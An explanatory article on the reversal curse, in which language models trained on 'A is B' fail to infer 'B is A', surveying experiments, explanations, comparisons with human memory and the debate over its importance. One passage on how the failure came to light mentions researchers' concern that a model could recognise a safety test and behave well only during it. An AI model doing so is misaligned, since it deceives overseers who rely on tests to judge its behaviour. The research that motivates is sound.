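# The Reversal Curse and Other Surprises in What Language Models Infer from Their Training Data

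## How a language model learns a fact, and how researchers test what it infers

The reversal curse is a failure of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to use a fact in the opposite order from the one in which they learned it. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may describe Tereshkova correctly but be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" unless its training text also gives the fact in the other order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure and summarized it by saying that a model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

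People make this inference so easily that they hardly notice it. Models also make it easily when the sentence is in the prompt, and have trouble only with facts learned in training. This failure belongs to a larger group of findings about which unstated conclusions models draw from their training text. By contrast, models in some of the other studies have inferred a rule that none of their training examples stated, or described habits of their own that no training sentence mentioned. Judging these results requires knowing how a training sentence changes a model and how researchers can tell an inference from a memory.

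### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To write text, the model picks a token, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Models that work from left to right like this are called autoregressive, and most language models in use today are of this type.

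The probability of a longer phrase is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A person's name may take five or six tokens, and the product soon becomes tiny. Researchers therefore use the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means an even chance, −4.6 means one chance in a hundred, and −10 means roughly one chance in 22,000.

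What the model predicts depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Training sets the weights by a guessing game. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real text, the training program compares them with the token that actually follows, and the weights shift so that this token becomes more probable. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, the penalty, or loss, is

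$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The loss grows with every token to which the model gave a low probability. Calculus then yields the gradient $\nabla L$, which lists for each weight how the loss would respond to a slight change in it. In a gradient update, the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

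$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

with $\eta$, the learning rate, fixing the size of the step.

Berglund's team invented the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The name comes first and is the source entity, A. The title is the target entity, B, which the model learns to predict from the name. An update on this sentence makes the title more probable after the words that precede it, but the model never predicts the name from the title, because the title comes later in the sentence. The sentence is therefore a forward fact, and "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" is a reverse query.

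The update makes small changes to weights that the model also uses for all other text, rather than storing a record of Hawthorne that the model could later look up from either direction. Predictions therefore also change on sentences that the model has not trained on. What a model infers from a sentence is determined by which of these other predictions change, and by how much.

### Weights and context

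Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on trillions of tokens that come mostly from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies fine-tune models to make them follow instructions, and researchers often do it to add new facts to a finished model.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. The user's text enters the context, which is the text the model uses to predict the next token, and affects the answer only while it stays there. The model's own output is also added to the context, token by token, so a model that writes out its working can use each step in the next one. Information can therefore reach an answer through the weights or through the context, and one can be far more reliable than the other. When Berglund and colleagues put an invented statement in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3 models reversed it almost every time.

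A language model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) cite an example from their own companion work. They pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of these people, and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose above 96%. This is why many experiments use paraphrase augmentation, which means training on many rewordings of each fact. A model trained on only one wording may fail even the forward question, in which case its failure on the reverse question would not show that reversal was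 the problem.

### Reasoning out of context

A language model reasons out of context when it reaches a conclusion that requires "non-trivial reasoning" and that reasoning "is not present in the context window" (Evans, 2026). *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a primer on the field, illustrates this with the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" A person would recall that Swift was born in 1989 and then that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. A model can write down the same two steps, but when told to answer immediately, it may also give Cela's name without 1989 appearing in the question or the answer. The reasoning may happen in the forward pass, a single run of the network from the text to the next-token probabilities. In other cases, part of it happens during training, as the updates compress many examples into something more general.

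The term "out-of-context" is older than this definition. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's group at Cambridge introduced it in a workshop abstract, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*. In *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on definitions stating that a random string, say "xyz", stood for a famous person, say Cleopatra. Questions about "xyz" appeared in separate training examples, but models answered new questions about "xyz" better if the training set included a correct definition. The researchers explained that they used "out-of-context" to describe this separation and to distinguish the effect from in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

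*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) borrowed the phrase and defined a version called sophisticated out-of-context reasoning. Let $x$ be a prompt and $d$ a training document, related in a way that only a sophisticated understanding of both would reveal. A model reasons out of context in this sense if $d$ influences its output on $x$. For example, $d$ might be a paper that describes a dataset of labelled examples without showing any, and $x$ an unlabelled item from that dataset. A model meets the definition if it uses the paper to guess the label and would have guessed differently without it. The team acknowledged that it had no rigorous account of "sophisticated understanding", and it excluded cases where the model writes out its reasoning steps.

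The 2023 definition is causal, since it depends on whether a particular document changed the output. Evans's definition concerns where the reasoning takes place. Read literally, it also covers a sum that a model does without writing out the steps, even though both numbers are in the prompt. Research on facts learned in training needs a stricter definition, in which neither the premises nor the steps appear in the context. Answering a reverse query meets this stricter definition, because the model has seen "A is B" only in training and has to infer "B is A" from it, a step that looks trivial to a person.

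### Inference or memory

If a model immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", it may have joined two facts, or its training text may have included a trivia page with that exact question. An almanac entry for 1989 could also have listed Swift's birth and Cela's prize a few lines apart. Evans thinks it improbable that models have memorised this answer, but concedes that one often cannot be sure in such cases. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that any single output fits many explanations, from memorisation to creative problem solving. Searching the training text would help, but outsiders rarely know what it contains, and even Grosse's team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the resources to search only a fraction of theirs.

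Right and wrong answers can both be hard to interpret. Allen-Zhu and Li discuss the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" A model may answer correctly because it saw the question in training, and it may answer incorrectly because it is bad at combining facts or because it has not reliably learned when Aristotle lived.

Synthetic facts deal with both problems. Researchers invent people, books or companies and train a model on text about them, so a correct answer can only come from that text. They can also ask the forward question first. If the model correctly completes "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of", it has learned the fact, so a failure on the reverse question must have another cause.

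The wording of the test matters too. A model that can only recite a training sentence might pass if the test began with the same words, so researchers use held-out prompts, which are questions and sentence openings that never occur in the training set. A model that has learned a fact might also fail because the type of question is unfamiliar. To reduce this risk, Allen-Zhu and Li include questions and answers about some of the invented people in training and test the model on questions about the others.

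The datasets in these controlled experiments are small and uniform compared with the web, and fine-tuning a finished model may not work the way pretraining does. Berglund and colleagues also acknowledge that models might generalise from natural text differently than they do from the study's invented facts, which GPT-4 wrote.

### Two scores

The simplest way to score answers is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that match the correct one word for word. The model answers at temperature zero, meaning it always picks the most probable next token. Exact matching works well for names but less well for descriptions, because a correct description in slightly different words counts as wrong.

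A score of zero can also hide partial learning. If training had raised the right name from one chance in a million to one in a thousand, the model would still output something else, and exact-match accuracy would not move. Berglund's team therefore measured the probability of the right answer directly. They gave the model a description $d$, read off the log-probability of the correct name $n$, and compared it with that of a name $n_r$ drawn at random from the same training set. A model that has linked the description to its owner should show

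$$\log P(n \mid d) > \log P(n_r \mid d).$$

The random name has to come from the training set because fine-tuning can make every name in that set more probable, whatever the question. Without this comparison, a rise in the correct name's probability would show only that the name appeared in training.

Berglund and colleagues grant that no test of outputs can settle what a model has deduced, since a model trained to predict human writing could have inferred the reversed fact without stating it. But they argue that the model's predictions should still change. Writers vary the order of their sentences, so a text that contains "A is B" is more likely to also contain "B is A", and a model that had learned this pattern in pretraining would give the reversed sentence a higher probability.

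### How the failure came to light

Berglund's team discovered the reversal failure while studying situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge that it is a model and of its current stage, such as testing or deployment. They worried that a model could learn about a safety test in training, later recognise the test and behave well only during it. As an experimental proxy, they fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots and checked whether the models then behaved as described. Two members, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, noticed that the order of information in the training text mattered.

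The reversal curse was first reported in September 2023, in the list of limitations at the end of *Taken out of context*. After fine-tuning on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model did not complete "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called" with Smith's name. Berglund and colleagues called this the "Curse of Reversal" and suggested shuffling the order of items in training data, much as image researchers flip pictures to exploit symmetry. The full paper followed within the month.

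Grosse's team had already reported the same asymmetry in August, using very different evidence. An influence function estimates how a model's weights, and so its outputs, would change if one more text were added to the training set. The team found that the texts with the most influence on the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was" consistently mentioned the office before the name. In tests with sentences about an invented president, flipping the order also sharply reduced the influence. Grosse and colleagues caution that their method estimates the effect of small changes around the finished weights and could miss what a full training run would do.

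Allen-Zhu and Li circulated their paper inside Meta on 18 September and made it public a week later, a few days after Berglund's. They had trained models from scratch on their synthetic biographies and tested, among other skills, whether the models could identify a person from the person's attributes, which they called inverse search. Accuracy was close to zero unless the training text gave the attributes before the person's name. Their models were small and their biographies formulaic, but the result does not depend on fine-tuning a finished model, which is the obvious objection to Berglund's experiments. It also does not depend on the approximations behind influence functions.

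In October, Krasheninnikov and colleagues at Cambridge also reported that their definitions did not help a model identify the person "xyz" stood for if the training sentence named the person before the string.

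## The fictitious-celebrity experiments

The main experiment of Berglund and colleagues uses 90 fictitious people. GPT-4 wrote a name and a description for each one, and the team randomly sorted these pairs into three subsets of 30. The name-first subset contains sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description-first subset contains sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". (The paper's abstract uses Hawthorne as a name-first example, but he belongs to the description-first subset.) The "both orders" subset states each fact in both orders, but in separate documents.

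The team also had GPT-4 reword every sentence 30 times without changing the order of name and description. This produced 3,600 documents, each a short sentence about one person. The name-first and description-first subsets have 900 documents each, and the facts stated in both orders have 1,800. The team then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 base models on these documents and tested them with ten held-out prompts per fact. Some prompts are questions, and others are sentence openings such as "Ever heard of Daphne Barrington? They're the person who".

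The largest model, with 175 billion weights, learned the facts but could not reverse them. On description-first facts, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. On name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. The 50.0% is low partly because exact matching is a strict way to score descriptions. Strict scoring cannot explain the 0.0%, because the right answer there is a name.

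A score of zero is worse than guessing, since a model that answered these reverse queries with random names from the name-first subset would be right one time in thirty (3.3%). Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and found the likely reason. Some training sentences put the name last, so the model learns to complete a description with one of the names from those sentences. Daphne Barrington's name never comes last, and the fine-tuned model always chose a wrong name that did, whatever the description.

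### The probability of the right name

A habit this strong could hide a faint link between Barrington's film and her name, which the log-probability test might still detect. For each name-first fact, Berglund's team averaged the log-probability of the correct name over ten held-out prompts that contained the description, and did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and fine-tuned each three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.

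In one run of the largest model, the correct name had an average log-probability of −10.47 and the random name −10.28. The other 11 runs gave similar results. The team applied two statistical tests to each run: a paired t-test, which checks whether two averages differ, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. A difference is conventionally called significant if one that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). Neither test found a significant difference in any run, and the lowest p-value was 0.07. In 11 of the 12 runs, the random name was slightly more probable than the correct one.

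This is stronger evidence than an accuracy of zero, which can hide partial learning, but the test has limited power. In one run of the smallest model, the two averages differed by 0.97, a factor of about 2.6 in probability, and the t-test still gave p = 0.15. With only 30 facts, the test could miss a two- or threefold improvement. The 12 runs also share the same 30 facts, so they are not 12 independent experiments. Successful learning has a much larger effect, though. In the trained order, fine-tuning makes names that GPT-4 had just invented the model's first choice almost every time.

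### Attempts to rescue the model

In replies to readers of their announcement post, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, members of the team said they wanted a counterexample in which a model infers the reverse order without training on any document where B comes before A. Adding reversed copies of the sentences might let the model answer questions in the reverse order, but it would not show that the model had inferred anything.

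The main experiment already included features meant to help the model generalize to the reverse order. The team used paraphrases because its earlier work had found that they help models generalize. The "both orders" subset described 30 people both ways so that the model might learn that facts of this kind hold in both directions and apply this to the other 60 people, but it did not. The team also tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update) on the smallest GPT-3, and 12 more on Meta's Llama-7b. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero in all of them. Making the model 500 times larger did not help either.

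Training on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases per fact, did not help either. The smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. The run is less informative about name-first facts, because the model got only 9.8% of those right even in the trained order. The team attributes this to the greater variety of wordings, which makes an exact match on a description less likely. Finally, they tried prompt tuning, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short string of artificial tokens placed before the input. After they tuned Llama-7b this way on 30 variations of the Barrington sentence, the model gave her name no higher a probability after her own description than after someone else's.

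Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their failed attempts do not prove that every attempt must fail. In *Is the Reversal Curse Real?*, Mayne (2023) offered a counterexample. After he fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on whole sentences linking Tom Cruise to an invented description, the model could produce the name from the description. The same procedure did not work for Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund's team replied that it had also trained on whole sentences, and that training on a single name may make the model say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question. The comparison with a random name guards against this, but it requires more than one name in the training set.

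Later models have the same problem. In Lampinen's 2025 tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero on the reversed celebrity facts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, then tested whether the model failed only because it had never practised producing the names. They added training examples that prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to output any name from the dataset, with no description, so that every celebrity's name served as a prediction target. The fine-tuned model still failed the reverse queries, even with 16 tries per question.

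The 90 celebrities are unrelated, so nothing else in the training set helps with a reverse query. Lampinen's group also trained Gemini on a connected set of invented facts, modelled on real categories of animals and objects, and fine-tuning alone reversed some of these facts at above-chance rates. They suggest that other sentences in the training data help the model make the connection indirectly. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" with the help of "eagles have wings", since having wings is typical of birds. Real-world facts usually come with related facts like this, so the celebrity set is an unusually pure test of reversal and perhaps an unusually hard one.

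### Reversed instructions

In another experiment, Berglund's team used instructions instead of descriptions of people. They wrote the instructions from 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One dataset put each pair in the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other used "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both forms describe the same behaviour, but the model learns to predict the answer from the question only with the first wording.

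For 1,000 of the pairs, the training set also included the question followed by its answer, so the models had many examples from which to learn what the instructions meant. The team tested them on the remaining 100 questions, for which they had seen only the instruction. Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights answered correctly more than 80% of the time if the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time if it had put the answer first.

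Berglund and colleagues attribute the 7% to chance. The answer to a question about childhood books is usually a book, so a model that names a book from its training set will sometimes be right. Accuracy in the answer-first condition fluctuated between 0% and 7% over 20 passes through the data. The experiment extends the finding beyond names and beyond sentences built on the word "is". It also weakens the suspicion that the celebrity model failed for lack of evidence about what the test would require, since the model here had seen a thousand solved examples.

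### The same fact in the prompt

The team also tested whether GPT-3 could make the inference when the facts were in the prompt instead of the training set. Each prompt contained three worked examples, then a celebrity fact in one order and a question about it in the other. Three of the four model sizes reversed every fact. The smallest reversed all the name-first facts and 96.67% of the description-first ones.

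This control is easy because the answer appears one sentence before the question, so the model only needs to copy it. Lampinen's harder version put the entire celebrity dataset into Gemini's prompt. The model had to find the right person among dozens before answering, and its accuracy was still close to the maximum. The cause therefore cannot be a lack of information or a failure to understand the question.

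### Deduction or meta-learning

Berglund and colleagues give two accounts of the failure. One, in the abstract of an early version of their paper, is that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". Identity is symmetric, so a model that learns A = B but cannot produce B = A has missed a very simple deduction. The in-context control narrows this claim considerably, since GPT-3 makes the deduction when the premise is in its prompt. The remaining claim is that training a model on "A is B" does not lead it to deduce "B is A" and store the result.

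Some readers doubted that the deduction was valid. A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log pointed out that "Socrates is a man" does not imply "man is Socrates", so a model might be right not to infer the reverse. Another replied that the team's examples are unambiguous because "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" picks out one person. Berglund's team argued that even if "is" might not mean identity, a model should still assign the reversed sentence a somewhat higher probability, but the log-probability test showed no increase.

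That reply relies on the other account, which treats the failure as one of meta-learning, or learning from past text how new text tends to behave. Let $n = d$ stand for a sentence "name is description" in the training distribution $D$, and let $n'$ and $d'$ be a name and a description that also occur there but which someone has paired at random. The claim is that

$$P_D(d = n) > P_D(d' = n').$$

Once a corpus contains "Barrington is the director", the sentence "the director is Barrington" becomes more likely than a random pairing of a director and a name. The log-probability test relies on this regularity in human writing, which doesn't depend on truth or belief. The deduction account can't be tested as directly, because no output settles what a model has deduced. The later version's abstract keeps only the meta-learning claim, although the introduction still discusses both.

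### Retrieving the name

Another possible explanation is that the model has learned the fact but cannot retrieve it when asked in the reverse order. *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), a blog post published the month after the paper, proposes that the curse comes from how networks look up knowledge and has no bearing on how well they reason. The best evidence comes from Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the name-first and description-first sentences from the celebrity dataset, then asked about each fact in two formats. One was an open question, scored by how many words of the correct answer appeared in the response. The other was a multiple-choice question with four options, where guessing gives 25%.

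| Training sentences | Question gives → asks for | Open question (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name → description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | description → name | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | description → name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |
| Description first | name → description | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

*Range of scores across the six models of Lin and colleagues, each an average of three training runs.*

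The models showed the reversal curse on open questions. On multiple-choice questions, however, models trained on name-first sentences could pick the right name for a description about as often as the right description for a name. More surprisingly, models trained on description-first sentences did no better than guessing in either direction. They could answer "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?" as an open question, but not when they had to pick Hawthorne's name from four options.

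Lin and colleagues explain both results by a "thinking bias", a tendency to use a person's name as the starting point for recalling biographical facts. A description-to-name question offers four names as options. A model trained on name-first sentences can recall the facts it learned about each name and choose the one that fits. A model trained on description-first sentences cannot recall anything from a name, and the description in the question does not help because the model does not start recall from descriptions.

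To test whether models start from names when recalling facts, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Even when a fact had been taught with the description first and the question included the description, 70.5% to 89.0% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked about the underwater symphony, "recalled" that another invented celebrity, Xavier Pendleton, had composed it, and chose his name. With real celebrities, the original chat models started from the name in more than 90% of cases. By one measure, names also influenced the answer more than descriptions did in the middle and later layers of the network. These observations fit the hypothesis but do not establish a cause, and the researchers leave the origin of the bias open.

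Extending fine-tuning from 3 passes through the data to 20 did little to improve scores. The researchers also added solved multiple-choice questions about other invented people, with and without written reasoning. Scores improved for the people in those questions but stayed near chance for everyone else.

Lin's group concludes that the reversal curse is more likely a deficiency of backward recall than a failure to understand that A and B are the same. The name-first results support this in one respect, because they show that models can use a fact as an identity. Mere association between a name and a description that had occurred together does not explain the results, since it would have worked equally well for description-first facts. But the results do not refute the narrower claim that training does not work out the reversed fact. Suppose that training stores only a one-way link from Barrington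 to her film. A model given four names can follow that link from each name and find the match, without ever having derived "the director is Barrington". One-way storage would therefore predict the multiple-choice success.

This works only if the options are in the context. Lampinen's team also used four names as options, but it compared the probabilities that Gemini gave to each one without showing the model the list. Accuracy was near zero. The comparison with Lin's scores is imperfect because the wrong names in Lampinen's test could include some that the model had learned as targets. Lin's test excluded such names by drawing all the options from one subset.

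A model can also list the candidates itself. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, by rewarding correct answers, to write out a long search through its memory before replying. Asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it went through the invented celebrities one at a time, rejecting Cassidy Hammond because she was an architect and Uriah Hawthorne because he was a composer. Each step uses forward recall, from name to description. The model did better than with plain fine-tuning alone, but its accuracy on a single attempt was still low, and well below its accuracy when the facts were in its prompt. It sometimes checked a candidate incorrectly, and it could not check names it had failed to recall.

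### Backward recall in people

People also find some things harder in reverse. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite psychological research showing that backward recall is harder. But they know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in language models, where learning one direction gives no help with the other. In the online discussion, one member of the team guessed that people also learn in one direction, but called the idea highly speculative. On this view, people appear to do better because they practise both orders when they rehearse, repeating "casa, house, casa, house".

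But the alphabet is a poor comparison for the celebrity facts, because it is a long sequence and each fact pairs a name with a description. Psychologists have studied memory for pairs for more than a century. Participants see two unrelated words, and the experimenter later gives one and asks for the other. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, reviewed this work and found that, with common words in both positions, people recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. This holds across different presentation rates, list lengths and delays. In his own experiment, Kahana tested each pair in both directions and found that success in one direction almost perfectly predicted success in the other, with a correlation close to 1. By this standard, people and models differ more than the backward-recall studies suggest.

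Kahana also describes conditions under which people recall word pairs better in one direction, and one resembles the training of a language model. In the anticipation method, participants repeatedly see the first word and must produce the second before it appears. Afterwards, they recall the pairs better forwards than backwards. A leading explanation is that the second word is more available because they have practised saying it and have only read the first. Lampinen's finding that Gemini favours names it has learned as targets looks like the same effect. But when psychologists made both words equally available, people's recall became symmetric again. Chaudhry's team did something similar by training Gemini to produce every name, and the reversal failure remained.

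The laboratory evidence has weaknesses. Participants usually see both words together and may rehearse them in both orders. They also take the test soon after studying, so their situation is in some ways more like that of a model with the pairs in its prompt. In related research, where people learn which picture goes with which, a review of 37 studies found that nearly all either showed the items at overlapping times or gave instructions that hinted at a two-way relation.

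Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, designed a task without these hints. In two experiments, sixty online participants learned to match pictures of odd objects with colour patterns, choosing one of two options on each trial. In the critical condition, if someone had learned to choose pattern 5 for object 5, then object 5 was the wrong choice when they were shown pattern 5. A participant with no reverse association should have no extra trouble on such trials. People did worse on them than on comparable trials without the conflict, even when a one-second gap separated the cue from the options. They had formed the reverse association without being taught it, even though it lowered their scores. However, each picture served equally often as cue and as answer, so availability was balanced here too.

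Animals mostly do not show this symmetry. Pigeons showed no sign of it in an earlier version of the task, and the first researchers to look for it in monkeys and baboons did not find it. Some pigeons have succeeded after extra training in matching each picture to itself, but such successes are rare in the published studies.

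## Reversal failures in pretrained models

Fine-tuning is an unusual way for a model to learn a fact. GPT-3 learned about the invented celebrities from a few thousand short sentences, after it had learned everything else from general text. The reversal curse could therefore be a by-product of fine-tuning on small invented datasets, and might not affect facts learned in pretraining. Three teams published evidence on this in 2023, using methods with different weaknesses.

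### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It identified the parent 79% of the time, which gave the team 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given each parent's name and asked for a child, GPT-4 succeeded 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

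The team calls its conclusions tentative, mainly because it did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. It suspects that the web rarely names the parent before the celebrity, but could not check this. A parent's name may also be a poor clue, since several people may share it and one person may use more than one name. Readers pointed out that Cruise's mother appears under different names, and a team member agreed that she was a poor choice of example.

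The team scored the child questions generously. They asked each one ten times, because GPT-4 might name a sibling of the celebrity, and counted a success if any answer was right. The average score over all the answers was 28%, so the ten tries did not create the gap. But the team warns that a slightly different prompt might raise the score. GPT-4 may also have refused some questions, since OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals.

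The choice of pairs exaggerates the gap. The 1,573 pairs came from GPT-4's own answers to the parent questions, so it necessarily scored 100% on these pairs when asked for the parent. The list excluded any pair that GPT-4 could complete only from parent to child.

To deal with refusals, the team repeated the test on Meta's Llama-1 base models, which had no instruction tuning or training on human feedback. All of them gave the correct answer a much higher probability when it was the parent than when it was the child, so refusals cannot be the whole explanation. The selection problem is also milder here, because Llama did not supply the list. But the Llama models presumably also learned from web text that mentions celebrities far more often than their parents.

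### Biographies in a controlled order

Researchers can know the order in which a model saw a fact if they write the training data themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, and trained models on them from scratch. Each biography begins with the person's name and has six sentences, which give the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models on reverse queries about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

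The hardest of the ten kinds of question gave only a birth date and asked for a full name. The easiest gave all six attributes and asked for a first name, of which there were only 400. Accuracy was near zero even on the easiest, whether the models saw the questions after pretraining or mixed in with the biographies from the start. It stayed near zero at a larger scale, with 5 million people, biographies reworded and reshuffled almost without limit, and models about 5.5 times larger.

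Accuracy improved only when the name first appeared in a later sentence, after some of the attributes. In one version of the data, every sentence began with the full name, and the models still failed, even though the name followed an attribute from the second sentence on. A likely reason is that a model can copy a name that is already in the context, so it gets no practice in recalling the name from an attribute.

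This is the strongest of the three lines of evidence because the models were trained from scratch on known data. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because the models had at most 24 layers and learned from formulaic text in which nothing else connected the people to their attributes. Real facts come with more related information, and Lampinen's group found that a connected set of invented facts made some reversals possible.

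Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4, between June and September 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Few people could do either, so the researchers added a task they considered easy for people, restoring the first character of a common four-character Chinese idiom. They estimate that a Chinese speaker with a middle-school education would get over 80% right, but GPT-4 had trouble with this too. They present these tests only as illustrations, since they could not know what GPT-4 had been trained on.

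GPT-4 could, however, find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote the verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear on web pages both before and after the text, so each step uses a fact in an order the model saw in training.

### Influence and word order

Retraining a large model with one extra sentence would be far too expensive, so Grosse and colleagues estimated the effect with influence functions, on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. They chose a prompt and a completion, such as "The first President of the United States was" and "George Washington". Let $f$ be the log-probability of the completion and $z$ a candidate training text. The influence of $z$ is then approximately

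$$-\nabla f(\theta)^\top \,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

The last factor is the gradient from an ordinary training step, and with the minus sign it gives the direction in which training on $z$ would push the weights. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to movement in each direction, and its inverse shrinks any push that would change many other predictions. The term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable and the weights close to where they were. The first factor, $\nabla f$, converts the resulting movement into a change in the log-probability of the completion. A high score means that one more copy of $z$ would make the completion more probable, while a score near zero means it would make little or no difference.

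To test the pattern they had seen in texts about Washington, the researchers wrote sentences about invented things. One prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings of this sentence had high influence as long as Pfaff's name came after the office. Putting the name first sharply reduced the influence but did not remove it. The researchers then deleted the office from the flipped sentence, and the influence stayed the same. The remaining influence therefore came only from the string "Zorald Pfaff", not from the information about who was president. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same pattern.

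The order of the languages also mattered for translation. The team took an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation, and looked for the training texts with the most influence on the Mandarin. Most of the top 100 had English first and Mandarin second. In one example, a text had an influence of 0.116 with English first and 0.030 with Mandarin first. Compared with the Mandarin alone, which had an influence of 0.020, adding the English raised the influence by about 0.10 when it came first and 0.01 when it came second.

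Grosse's evidence comes from pretrained models and extends the effect from facts to a skill. But the scores are estimates, and they cover only the weights in the network's multilayer perceptron layers, which other researchers regard as a store of factual associations. The models are also private, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. Still, if the effect were a by-product of fine-tuning, it would not have appeared in this study or in Allen-Zhu and Li's.

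### The dispute over importance

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, accepted the finding but doubted that it mattered. In the online discussion of Berglund's paper, he argued that when an approximate system falls short of an ideal standard, the standard itself may be at fault unless the flaw also harms performance on something people care about. Hardly anyone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The failure does no harm if nobody asks, and if people did ask, the question and its answer would turn up in the training data, where a model could memorise them.

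He also suggested that one-way lookup might be desirable. "A mothered B" does not imply "B mothered A", and even sentences with "is" often cannot be reversed. For example, a white horse is a horse, but a horse need not be white. A model would have to learn which relations are reversible, and storing facts so that they can be looked up from both ends may be harder for a network than storing them for lookup from one.

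A member of Berglund's team replied that an association from B to A is useful even when the relation runs one way, because "A mothered B" makes sentences such as "B knows A" more likely. This answers the point about logic well, but not the point about cost. A model that predicts text needs only the association, and the log-probability test found no such association. Another reply from the team conceded that the failure was probably not a serious obstacle in practice, since nobody had noticed it before 2023.

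Owain Evans, a coauthor of the paper, defended the work on other grounds. He was less interested in reversal than in which inferences a model can make from its training data. His group had already found models that combined facts from separate documents without writing out any steps. He thought such inferences were relevant to whether a model could acquire situational awareness or unintended goals. Knowing which inferences fail helps answer that question, even if few users ever need them.

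Evans agreed that facts people care about tend to appear in both orders. His practical worry was about important facts that are rare in the training data because they are new, underrated or misunderstood. A model would need such facts to help with original scientific research. Berglund and colleagues similarly argue that large and varied training data may hide the reversal curse by repeating useful information in different orders. But most entities get few mentions, so for many of them one of the orders will be rare.

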